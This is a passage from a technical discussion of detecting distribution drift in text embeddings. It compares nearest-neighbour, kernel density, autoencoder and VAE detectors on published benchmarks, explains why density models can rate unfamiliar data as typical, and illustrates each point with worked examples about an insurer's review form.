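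Five of the twelve tests use DBpedia, so an average over all twelve gives more than 40% of its weight to encyclopedia entries.

### Kernels, neighbours and reconstruction

Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small round normal distribution, the kernel, at each of the $n$ training embeddings $z_i$ and averages them:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal N(z;\, z_i,\, h^2 I)$$

This is a Gaussian mixture with one component per training text, all with equal weight and the same width $h$. It needs no expectation-maximisation, but someone has to choose $h$.

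The k-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) uses the distance from a new embedding to its $k$-th nearest training embedding as the drift score. Xiao and Fan set $k$ to 3. A large distance means that few training texts lie nearby, so the score roughly measures how low the density is.

Suppose a training set of eight insurance reviews has one-dimensional embeddings, with complaints at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and praise at 10, 11, 12 and 13. A new complaint is at 1.5, and a strange text is at 6.5, in the gap between the two groups. The third-nearest training review is 1.5 away from the complaint and 4.5 away from the strange text, so KNN correctly ranks the strange text as more unusual. KDE with bandwidth $h = 1$ gives the same ranking, since the density is about 540 times higher at the complaint. With $h = 20$, the density is 3% higher at the strange text, so KDE ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

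The reason is that a very wide kernel hardly falls off over the distances between the texts. Leaving out the constant in front of the exponential, the density is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2/2h^2} \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 + v}{2h^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training embedding and $v$ is the average squared distance of the training embeddings from $\mu$. Only $\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2$ depends on the new text, so KDE with a wide kernel ranks texts by their distance from $\mu$, which is exactly 6.5 in this example.

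An autoencoder compresses an embedding to a shorter code and reconstructs it, like a VAE without the random draw and the KL term. Its drift score is the reconstruction error. In the two-dimensional picture with round clouds at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), a linear autoencoder with a one-number code would keep the horizontal coordinate and set the vertical one to 0. It would reconstruct the dress review at (2, 4) as (2, 0), with a squared error of 16. It would reconstruct texts at (0, 0) and (50, 0) exactly, although training reviews are rare or absent at both points. Reconstruction error is therefore not a density, even when it works well as a drift score.

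### How much each choice matters

On Reuters, the average AUROC over the ten detectors is 76.3% for GloVe, 80.3% for averaged BERT vectors and 92.5% for the best LLaMA-2 embedding. Without contrastive training, LLaMA-2 scores between 61% and 65%, well below GloVe, so a large model doesn't guarantee a good result.

The next table compares the choice of embedding with the choice of detector. The middle column gives the lowest and highest embedding scores, averaged over detectors, and the last column gives the lowest and highest detector scores, averaged over embeddings.

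| Dataset | Range across embeddings | Range across detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 60.1–92.5 | 71.4–87.6 |
| SMS | 40.3–91.4 | 59.9–81.9 |
| Enron | 57.7–89.5 | 61.9–87.5 |
| IMDB | 43.7–56.5 | 40.1–56.8 |

The choice of embedding matters more than the choice of detector on the first three datasets, although a range over 33 embeddings would tend to be wider than a range over ten detectors anyway. On IMDB, every embedding averages close to chance.

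These averages hide large differences between detectors. With OpenAI's largest embedding, KNN reaches 73.4% on IMDB, KDE reaches 55.0%, and ECOD, which checks how extreme each coordinate is on its own, gets 31.4%. The 54.8% average therefore understates how well this embedding can separate praise from complaint. Prompting a language model can also separate them. In a smaller test, Xiao and Fan showed Mistral 100 positive reviews in a prompt and asked it to rate how abnormal other reviews were. It scored 73.1% on IMDB, compared with 54.7% for KNN on Mistral's embeddings. Over all twelve datasets, though, prompting averaged 55.9% and KNN averaged 79.2%.

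The averages also understate how well OpenAI's embeddings perform. One neural detector, DPAD, scores almost exactly 50% on nearly all of them, probably because its training failed. Excluding DPAD raises the average for OpenAI's largest embedding on Reuters from 92.1% to 96.8%, which would put it ahead of LLaMA-2.

Xiao and Fan conclude that neural detectors have no advantage over simpler ones on embeddings from large language models. They compare each detector's best result over all the embeddings, where KNN averages 90.7% and the autoencoder 89.5%. But finding the best embedding for a dataset requires labelled OOD texts, which a team usually lacks. The average over all 33 embeddings is highest for the autoencoder at 78.9%, followed by KNN at 77.7% and KDE at 73.4%. KNN still looks like a sensible default, since it needs no training and is nearly as accurate as the autoencoder on this average.

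They also found that multiplying one number for the embedding by one number for the detector predicts most of the scores. When they hid half of a dataset's scores, they could predict the hidden ones this way with an average error of 2.5% to 7%. A team could therefore test some embedding-detector pairs and estimate the rest, but it would still need labelled OOD texts for those tests. The small errors are less impressive than they look, because the smallest is on IMDB, where most scores are near 50% and a constant guess would do fairly well.

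### Crowded vectors

The results on DBpedia-1 show that one embedding can suit some detectors and not others:

| Embedding | KDE | KNN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 90.9 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| BERT, averaged | 79.4 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| LLaMA-2 with supervised contrastive training, averaged | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| OpenAI's largest | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

BERT scores higher than GloVe with KNN and the autoencoder but more than 11 points lower with KDE. BERT's vectors evidently contain the information that separates schools from companies, but KDE doesn't detect it. A likely explanation is that the kernel is wide, which would make KDE measure distance from the average, and that this distance is a poor way to tell the two apart in BERT's embeddings. Xiao and Fan don't state the kernel width. On Enron, however, with Mistral's end-of-text vectors before contrastive training, KDE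 scores 98.5% and KNN scores 84.2%.

Averaged vectors from BERT-like models tend to lie in a narrow cone. Uppaal and colleagues found that film reviews embedded with a frozen RoBERTa were on average 6 degrees from the centre of their class. Two reviews in the same class at that angle are at most 12 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.978 whatever they are about. This can happen when all embeddings share a large common part. If each embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1, and the individual vectors are perpendicular to the common one and to each other, any two texts have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the average embedding removes the common part, and the cosine similarity drops to 0. The common part doesn't affect Euclidean distances, because it cancels when one embedding is subtracted from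 another.

Euclidean distance has a different problem: a few directions can have far more variance than the rest. For example, an embedding might have one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and 100 coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.3. For ordinary texts, the squared distance from the average is about 109, with a standard deviation of about 141, nearly all of it from the high-variance coordinate. An OOD text shifted by 1 in each of ten low-variance coordinates has a squared distance only 10 higher on average, so Euclidean distance barely separates it from ordinary texts.

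A high-variance coordinate dominates KNN distances less when there are many training texts, because some of them will nearly match the new text in that coordinate. The remaining distance to those neighbours comes mostly from the low-variance coordinates.

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. One subtracts the average and multiplies by a matrix $W$ chosen so that $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training embeddings:

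$$z' = W(z - \mu), \qquad \lVert z'_1 - z'_2\rVert^2 = (z_1 - z_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z_1 - z_2)$$

In the example, the squared distance from the average is now about 101 for ordinary texts, with a standard deviation of 14. The shift adds 111, so the previously undetectable text is now almost eight standard deviations above the typical value for ordinary texts.

The right-hand formula shows that Euclidean distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it. The Gaussian detectors in the previous section therefore whiten implicitly, and so does each component of a mixture with full covariances. KDE, KNN and autoencoders don't, so whitening could help them most. Like Mahalanobis distance, whitening needs either many training texts or shrinkage. Xiao and Fan don't report results with whitening, so their benchmark doesn't show how much it would help.

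### What contrastive training changes

Contrastive training changes the network itself. For a text with embedding $u$ and a partner with embedding $v$, the usual loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(u,\,v)/t}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u,\,v_j)/t}}$$

The sum runs over the partner and a set of randomly chosen texts, and $t$ is a small constant. Suppose the sum covers 100 texts, $t$ is 0.05, and the partner has a cosine of 1. If the vectors are crowded together and the other 99 texts have a cosine of 0.99, the partner's share of the sum is 1.2%, barely above the 1% expected from a random guess. If the others have a cosine of 0.1, its share is over 99.99%. The network can therefore reduce the loss only by spreading unrelated texts apart.

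*Text-ADBench* allows a fairly direct test of this, because it includes three versions of each language model. The first was trained only to fill in hidden tokens. The second had further contrastive training without labels, in which each text is paired with itself, passed through the network again with different units randomly switched off. The third had contrastive training on labelled pairs instead. The table gives the average AUROC over all ten detectors and twelve datasets, calculated from Xiao and Fan's results.

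| Model | Pooling | Hidden tokens only | Contrastive, no labels | Contrastive, labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Average | 62.7 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | End of text | 60.7 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA-3 | Average | 71.1 | 71.3 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA-3 | End of text | 75.6 | 68.3 | 79.2 |
| Mistral | Average | 71.4 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| Mistral | End of text | 76.2 | 76.3 | 79.3 |

Training on labelled pairs helps in every row, by between 3 and 20 points. Training without labels greatly improves LLaMA-2 but does little for Mistral and makes LLaMA-3's end-of-text vectors worse. Both methods push unrelated texts apart, so spreading the vectors can't fully explain the gains from labelled pairs. Those pairs also teach the network which texts mean the same thing.

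The end-of-text vector beats the average in six of the nine comparisons, and the weighted average gives nearly the same results as the plain one. With BERT, the single-token vector does worse than the average. On Reuters, the first-token vector has a mean score of 60.1%, compared with 80.3% for the average of all tokens. Neither pooling method is best for every model, and a team that uses a ready-made sentence transformer should normally keep the pooling the model was trained with.

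### Small models, spam and hate speech

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the sentence transformer that DetAIL uses, which Xiao and Fan didn't test. It pairs eight embedding models with eight detectors on six datasets of spam, fake news and offensive language. The table shows the AUROC of KNN for four of the embeddings. Cao and colleagues searched for good detector settings, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

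| Embedding | Email spam | COVID-19 fake news | Hate speech | SMS spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.1 | 84.7 | 50.3 | 56.6 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 96.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.2 | 86.7 | 49.9 | 53.9 |
| OpenAI's largest | 91.2 | 95.4 | 62.9 | 17.0 |

MiniLM, with 23 million parameters, has the best result on email spam. It took 3.6 seconds to embed the emails, while Llama, with 1.2 billion parameters, took 546 seconds. MiniLM is probably good enough for an insurer that mainly wants to catch junk in its review form, but it trails OpenAI's largest embedding by 11 points on fake news.

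Spam emails often contain links, deliberate misspellings and repeated phrases, which distinguish them from normal emails. Cao and colleagues found that hate speech, by contrast, is scattered among the ordinary tweets in the embedding space, and few combinations of embedding and detector exceed 60% on it. They suggest that recognising hate speech often requires picking up on sarcasm or knowing the rest of the conversation. For example, a tweet claiming that everyone in the #MeToo movement is racist lies in the middle of the normal tweets.

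Their other dataset of offensive language has only 21 offensive tweets among 641. With so few, the AUROC of a detector that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best result at default settings, 55.9%, is only about one standard deviation above chance, so it is not evidence that the detector works. Small differences between embeddings on this dataset are not meaningful either.

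### Anomalies in the training data

The 17.0% on SMS spam is far below chance. In 83% of pairs, KNN gave the ordinary message a more anomalous score than the spam. Cao and colleagues deliberately left the spam in when fitting the detectors, because real training data are seldom clean. About 3% of the data therefore came from the class that the detectors were supposed to find.

They also observed that spam messages form compact clusters, which probably explains the score. In the earlier example of eight insurance reviews on a line, suppose that four slightly varied copies of a spam message lie at 30, 30.1, 30.2 and 30.3. If the training data contain only the reviews, the third-nearest training text to the spam at 30 is 19 away, and KNN flags it easily. If the training data also contain the four spam messages, the third-nearest other text is only 0.3 away, compared with 2 or 3 for the genuine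 reviews, so the spam looks more typical than any review.

Xiao and Fan's KNN detector scored 78.0% on SMS spam with the same OpenAI embedding but only ordinary messages in the training set. The two benchmarks also differ in data preparation and possibly in $k$, so contamination may not explain the entire 61-point gap. Averaged BERT vectors scored only 33.4% even with clean training data.

An insurer could have the same problem if a spammer submitted one advertisement fifty times while the training reviews were being collected. Removing near-duplicates before fitting would help. A larger $k$ would also help, because in the example the fourth-nearest text to the spam at 30 is a genuine review 17 away. A density model has no $k$ to increase, and a mixture with enough components could fit one of them to the advertisement.

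### A test of the variational autoencoder

Neither *Text-ADBench* nor *TAD-Bench* includes a Gaussian mixture or a VAE, the two models in DetAIL. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLP-ADBench*, tested a VAE on eight datasets, with a held-out class as the OOD texts and only normal texts in the training set. They used BERT and OpenAI's largest embedding. These are the average AUROCs for the VAE and three other detectors:

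| Detector | BERT | OpenAI's largest |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58.0 | 62.6 |
| Autoencoder | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Local outlier factor | 68.9 | 82.0 |
| LUNAR | 68.8 | 86.3 |

The local outlier factor compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours. LUNAR trains a neural network on the distances between a text and its neighbours. Both beat the VAE by a wide margin, and the margin is wider with the better embedding.

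The VAE also does worse than the plain autoencoder in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and embedding, and better in only one. In the other three, the two scores agree to four decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Li and colleagues may have made a copying error, or both networks may have reconstructed every text as the average without using their codes.

Li and colleagues ran every detector with its default settings, which may have been particularly unfair to the VAE because its results depend so much on the weight of the KL term. DetAIL's VAE also had an easier task, because the drifted texts came from entirely different datasets, so its good results are consistent with poor ones on held-out classes. Li and colleagues' results still give no reason to prefer a VAE to a nearest-neighbour detector.

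None of the three benchmarks includes results for Gaussian mixtures. KDE is the most similar method, but its round kernels can't adapt to directions with different variances. That ability is the main advantage of a mixture with full covariances on crowded BERT vectors.

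## When density models rate unfamiliar data as familiar

Spam in the training data probably explains some of the AUROCs far below 50% in those benchmarks. But even with clean training data and a perfect fit, a density model can rate unfamiliar texts as typical, because a point can have high density even when little of the data lies near it.

### The empty centre of a Gaussian

Suppose the whitened embeddings of insurance reviews follow a standard normal distribution in 384 dimensions, so the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density at an embedding $z$ is

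$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2 - 192\log 2\pi$$

which is highest at the centre. The squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is a sum of 384 terms that average 1, so for a typical review it is 384, give or take 28. The log-density at the centre is therefore 192 higher than at a typical review, which makes the density about $10^{83}$ times higher. Yet fewer than one review in $10^{53}$ would lie even within half the typical distance of the centre.

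The reason is that there is far more space further from the centre. The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ is proportional to $r^{383}$, so moving from $r = 10$ to $r = 20$ multiplies it by about $10^{115}$, while the density falls by a factor of only $10^{65}$.

A one-sided threshold that flags 5% of insurance reviews flags squared lengths above about 431. A text at the centre passes with the best possible score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose a two-sided test instead. It checks whether the log-density of a batch of $M$ inputs is close to the usual value, rather than merely high:

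$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(z_m) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the distribution, which they estimate from the training data. They set $\epsilon$ by drawing many batches from held-out data. For a single insurance review and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test passes squared lengths from about 330 to 438, so it flags the text at the centre. The upper limit rises from 431 to 438, which makes the test only slightly less sensitive to texts far from the centre.

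Real texts could lie near the centre if their embeddings vary less than those of the training texts. Suppose film reviews have the same average embedding as insurance reviews but only a third of the standard deviation in every direction, perhaps because they are longer. Their squared lengths are then about 43, give or take 3, so the one-sided threshold passes all of them and the two-sided test flags them all. This would explain why DetAIL's mixture passed nearly all the film reviews, and a histogram of its log-likelihoods would show whether the explanation is right.

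The two-sided test also misses some unfamiliar texts, because it reduces 384 coordinates to one number. A text with a first coordinate of 19.6 and zeros elsewhere has a squared length of 384 and passes, although that coordinate is nearly 20 standard deviations from its mean.

### Image models that prefer the wrong images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of failure in neural networks that model the density of images. One of these networks, Glow, is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns images into normally distributed vectors and so gives an exact density. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

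| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Bits, held-out images | Bits, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.96 | 1.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 3.46 | 2.39 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the second row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A VAE and PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, also ranked the same two pairs in the wrong order. Glow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its training images, and Glow trained on ImageNet did the same for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. Glow trained on SVHN's house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, so the effect is not symmetric.

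Nalisnick and colleagues explain the CIFAR-10 result much like the film-review example. The pixel values of SVHN have roughly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 but smaller variances, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and unfamiliar data with the same mean and covariance $\Sigma_q$, the average log-density of the unfamiliar data is higher by

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}(\Sigma - \Sigma_q)\big)$$

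For the film reviews this is $\tfrac12 \times 384 \times (1 - \tfrac19)$, or about 171. They derived an approximation of the same form for a simplified Glow. It predicts that moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and the likelihood did rise when they tested this.

A 2019 paper applied the typicality test to these image models, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged.

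| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger batches help because the average log-likelihood of a batch varies less than that of a single image. They don't help in the last row, where the log-likelihoods of letters and clothing have almost the same distribution. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) also object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that in most applications a batch mixes familiar and unfamiliar data. An insurer whose form receives one dress review among 24 insurance reviews probably wouldn't detect the dress review from the batch average.

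### Densities depend on the coordinates

A better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, consider a detector that knows the true density exactly, and ask what happens if someone describes the same data in different coordinates. If an invertible function $f$ maps each embedding $z$ to $f(z)$, the density changes as follows:

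$$p_{\text{new}}(f(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{\lvert\det J_f(z)\rvert}$$

$J_f(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and its determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $z$. Stretching a region spreads its data out and lowers the density there.

A linear map scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it changes every log-density by the same amount and doesn't change how the texts rank. This holds for the true density and for a full-covariance Gaussian refitted after the map. It doesn't hold for methods with round kernels, such as KDE, so whitening can change their rankings.

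A nonlinear map can stretch some regions more than others. In one dimension, a standard normal distribution has a density of 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at 2. The map $f(z) = z + 3\tanh(3z)$ is invertible, stretches the space around 0 tenfold and leaves it almost unstretched around 2. In the new coordinates the densities are 0.040 and 0.054, so the point at 0 looks more unusual than the point at 2, although the map loses no information and both models give the correct density in their own coordinates.

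Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any ranking of the points, some invertible map that changes only one coordinate produces densities in that order. Another map gives every point the same density. In two or more dimensions, a map can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so the typicality test is no more reliable.

Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly should remain an anomaly in any invertible representation. Someone who uses a sentence transformer could reject this, since such an encoder is meant to make distance reflect meaning. Le Lan and Dinh would accept that choosing a representation brings in prior knowledge, but they want people to state and justify it. They also acknowledge that developers rarely design inputs to confuse a density model. Their proofs show that a good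 ranking isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that ordinary encoders produce bad rankings. Still, if an insurer replaces one encoder with another, the ranking of its reviews can change even if both encoders preserve all the information in the text.

### What a VAE can reconstruct

A VAE adds another source of error, because its decoder produces an output for every possible code, including codes that no training text uses. If an unfamiliar text lies near one of those outputs, the VAE can reconstruct it well.

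The two-dimensional picture with round clouds at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) makes this easy to calculate. Take a VAE with a linear encoder, a linear decoder and a one-number code $h$. The best fit has a decoder $g(h) = (2h, 0)$ with noise variance 1, and an encoder that gives a text at $(z_1, z_2)$ a code with mean $0.4z_1$ and variance 0.2. The loss, again without its constant, is

$$\underbrace{0.02z_1^2 + 0.5z_2^2 + 0.40}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.08z_1^2 + 0.40}_{\text{KL}}$$

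| Text | Position | Reconstruction | KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable insurance review | (2, 0) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Lukewarm review | (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Advertisement full of superlatives | (6, 0) | 1.12 | 3.28 | 4.40 |
| Favourable dress review | (2, 4) | 8.48 | 0.72 | 9.20 |

The advertisement and the dress review are equally far from the favourable centre, and the true density is almost the same at both points. But the VAE reconstructs the advertisement much better, because the advertisement lies along the line of the decoder's outputs. By reconstruction error alone, it would score only slightly worse than an ordinary favourable review. The lukewarm review has the lowest loss of the four, although few insurance reviews are lukewarm.

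A nonlinear decoder can fit the data more closely than a linear one. But it is trained only on codes that the encoder draws for training texts, so its output for other codes could still resemble unfamiliar texts. The VAEs that Nalisnick and colleagues tested in 2018 gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood overall, but this doesn't show how well the VAEs reconstructed those images. Decoder output that resembles unfamiliar texts could explain the VAE's poor results on text in *NLP-ADBench*, but those results don't establish that it does.

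### Embeddings instead of pixels

The most encouraging reply to the 2018 results is that the networks learned from raw pixels, while text detectors use embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows reach high likelihoods on images by predicting some pixels from the others, which works because neighbouring pixels have similar colours in nearly all images. A flow that learns this from photographs of animals can therefore predict the pixels in images of house numbers just as well, and plain images are especially easy to predict.

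They then extracted embeddings from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted the same type of flow to those. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Raw pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 100.0 |
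| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |

None of the embedding results is below chance. The embeddings have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so having fewer dimensions probably doesn't explain the improvement. The 73.3% result shows that embeddings don't always solve the problem, even when a person would never confuse the two sets of images. On two datasets of physics measurements, where each column already has a meaning, the flows scored between 71% and 88%.

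Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that fitting the training data well can't guarantee good detection. For any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that matches it at every training point and takes arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points. Both have the same likelihood on the training set, so which one is learned depends only on the design of the model and how it is trained. A Gaussian mixture is safer than a flow in this respect, because its density must fall off smoothly around a few centres.

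### Whether density is the right quantity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no improvement to the density model would be enough. A user wants to know how likely it is that a text comes from another distribution. Let $\pi$ be the share of production texts that are OOD, $q$ the density of their embeddings and $p$ the density of the training embeddings. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is OOD are

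$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

A density model estimates only $p$. If $q$ is constant, meaning that OOD texts are spread evenly over the embedding space, ranking texts by low density gives the same order as ranking them by these odds. For other choices of $q$, the two orders can differ. An even spread in one set of coordinates is uneven in another, which is why Le Lan and Dinh could reorder densities by changing coordinates. Such a change does not affect the ratio $q/p$, because it divides both densities by the same factor at each point.

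Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with training data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the training data is centred at 0 and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred at −2 fits the training data badly but gives 92.1%, because its density keeps falling from the training data towards the OOD data.

They found a similar conflict in a Gaussian mixture, with one component per class, on the embeddings of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. As they moved the covariances towards the identity matrix, the mixture fit ordinary images less well but detected OOD images better at every step. This resembles the shrinkage teams use when they have few training texts. A team that chose the amount of shrinkage by held-out log-likelihood would have picked the worst detector in this experiment.

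Their other main objection is that a classifier may never learn the features a detector needs. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' embeddings largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%. Where the embeddings did contain useful information, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions requires seeing the OOD images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

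This objection applies less to a frozen sentence transformer than to a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, because the sentence transformer has learned from text on many subjects. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally helps. However, even with a very large image network pretrained without labels, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 95%.

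The one-dimensional example can also be used against their argument about density. If the OOD data had a mean of −2 instead of 2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 14.5%, while the correct model would still score 85.5%. A distorted model helps only if its distortion happens to suit the drift, so a team that doesn't know what drift to expect has good reason to model $p$ accurately.

A team that does know something about $q$ should use that knowledge. An insurer that often receives spam could collect examples and train a classifier to separate them from genuine reviews. Li and colleagues tested this approach by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then flagged bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. The spam classifier would probably miss dress reviews in the same way, so the insurer would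 still need a density score for drift it hadn't anticipated.

### How far this carries over to text

The geometry of the Gaussian and the change-of-coordinates formula apply to text embeddings as much as to images, because they are mathematics. The experimental results are harder to carry over to text because most come from other kinds of data. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the typicality test on images, Kirichenko and colleagues used images and physics data, and the mixture that improved as its fit got worse used image embeddings. Li and colleagues' one text experiment concerns a classifier's confidence rather than density. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it pairs from SNLI, another dataset for the same task. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than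 guessing.

Reversed rankings do occur with text embeddings. Xiao and Fan's nearest-neighbour detector rated SMS spam as more typical than ordinary messages, even though its training data was clean. They didn't test whether the spam was packed more tightly than the ordinary messages, as images of house numbers are packed more tightly than CIFAR-10 images. But density models can work well on text embeddings, since Podolskiy and colleagues detected most unfamiliar requests with a Gaussian score.

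An insurer can check its detector by adding a lower threshold at the 2.5th percentile of the drift scores of held-out reviews. Of 1,000 production reviews from the same distribution, about 25 should score below it. If 200 do, suspiciously many of the new texts are scoring as highly typical, and someone should read them even though the usual upper threshold would not flag them.

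## Changes in background and changes in label-relevant meaning

A text can be unusual in ways that don't affect its label. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He use this observation to compare density models with a simpler method, the classifier's own confidence.

### Background and semantic features

They assume that any representation of a text $x$ splits into two parts. The semantic features $\phi_s$ depend on the label, as "excellent" does in a review. The background features $\phi_b$, such as the word "premium", are equally common under every label. The two parts are also independent of each other:

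$$p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$$

A background shift changes the distribution of $\phi_b$, and a semantic shift changes that of $\phi_s$. Dress reviews arriving through the insurer's form would be a background shift. Customers starting to use the form to ask how to cancel a policy would be a semantic shift, because a question is neither praise nor complaint, so the classifier has no correct label for it.

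The classifier's confidence, $\max_y p(y \mid x)$, depends only on the semantic features. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A density keeps both factors:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(\phi_s) + \log p(\phi_b)$$

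In the two-dimensional picture with round clouds, the horizontal axis is semantic and the vertical axis is background. The probability that a text at $(z_1, z_2)$ is favourable is $1/(1+e^{-4z_1})$, which doesn't depend on $z_2$.

| Text | Position | Density, relative to a cloud's centre | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable insurance review | (2, 0) | 1 | 99.97% |
| Question about cancelling | (0, 0) | 0.27 | 50% |
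| Favourable dress review | (2, 4) | 0.0003 | 99.97% |
| Advertisement full of superlatives | (6, 0) | 0.0003 | almost 100% |

The question stands out for its low confidence but not for its density, since about a quarter of ordinary insurance reviews have a lower density. The dress review stands out for its low density. The advertisement is also a semantic shift, but confidence doesn't detect it, because confidence falls only for texts that lie between the classes and the advertisement lies far on the favourable side.

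Besides the two assumptions above, the derivation requires the features to be independent within each class. This is often false for language. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller and a complaint about an insurer, so the subject of a review can change which label a word supports. The derivation also uses the true probabilities, whereas a trained classifier may have accidentally learned to use some background features, and its confidence will then change with them.

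### The simulation in 200 dimensions

Arora, Huang and He tested the argument without fitting errors by generating data from a mixture of two Gaussians in 200 dimensions and giving both detectors the true distribution. For the semantic shift, 40 coordinates were semantic, with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The remaining 160 had a mean of 0 in both classes, and every coordinate had variance 1. They drew OOD data with another set of 40 semantic coordinates and varied the overlap between the two sets in steps of 10%. Confidence generally detected the shift better than density. Both detectors were nearly perfect when the sets did not overlap and fell to chance when the sets were identical.

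To test background shift, they moved all the background coordinates by the same amount and varied how many of the 200 coordinates were background. Density did better as the shift grew, but confidence didn't improve because the ideal classifier gives background coordinates a weight of zero.

The density detects the shift less well than the classifier's confidence because it also adds up the noise in coordinates that haven't changed. The size of this effect can be estimated roughly. The ideal classifier sums the 40 semantic coordinates, and for ordinary data the sum is about 40 away from zero, with a standard deviation of 6.3. If half the semantic coordinates are replaced by others, the sum averages only 20 away from zero, which gives confidence an AUROC of 98.7%. The density depends on the squared distance to the nearest centre, which averages 200 for ordinary data and 240 for the shifted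 data. With standard deviations above 20, that gives an AUROC of about 90%.

If all 160 background coordinates move by 0.5 instead, the squared distance again rises by 40, so the density again scores about 90%. The sum the classifier uses does not change, so the classifier's confidence scores 50%.

This simulation favors confidence as a drift signal because replacing semantic coordinates always moves the data towards the boundary between the classes, and never beyond the clusters, where the advertisement lies.

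### GPT-2 in place of an embedding density

The tests on real text don't use a density over embeddings. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the training texts and used its perplexity as the drift score:

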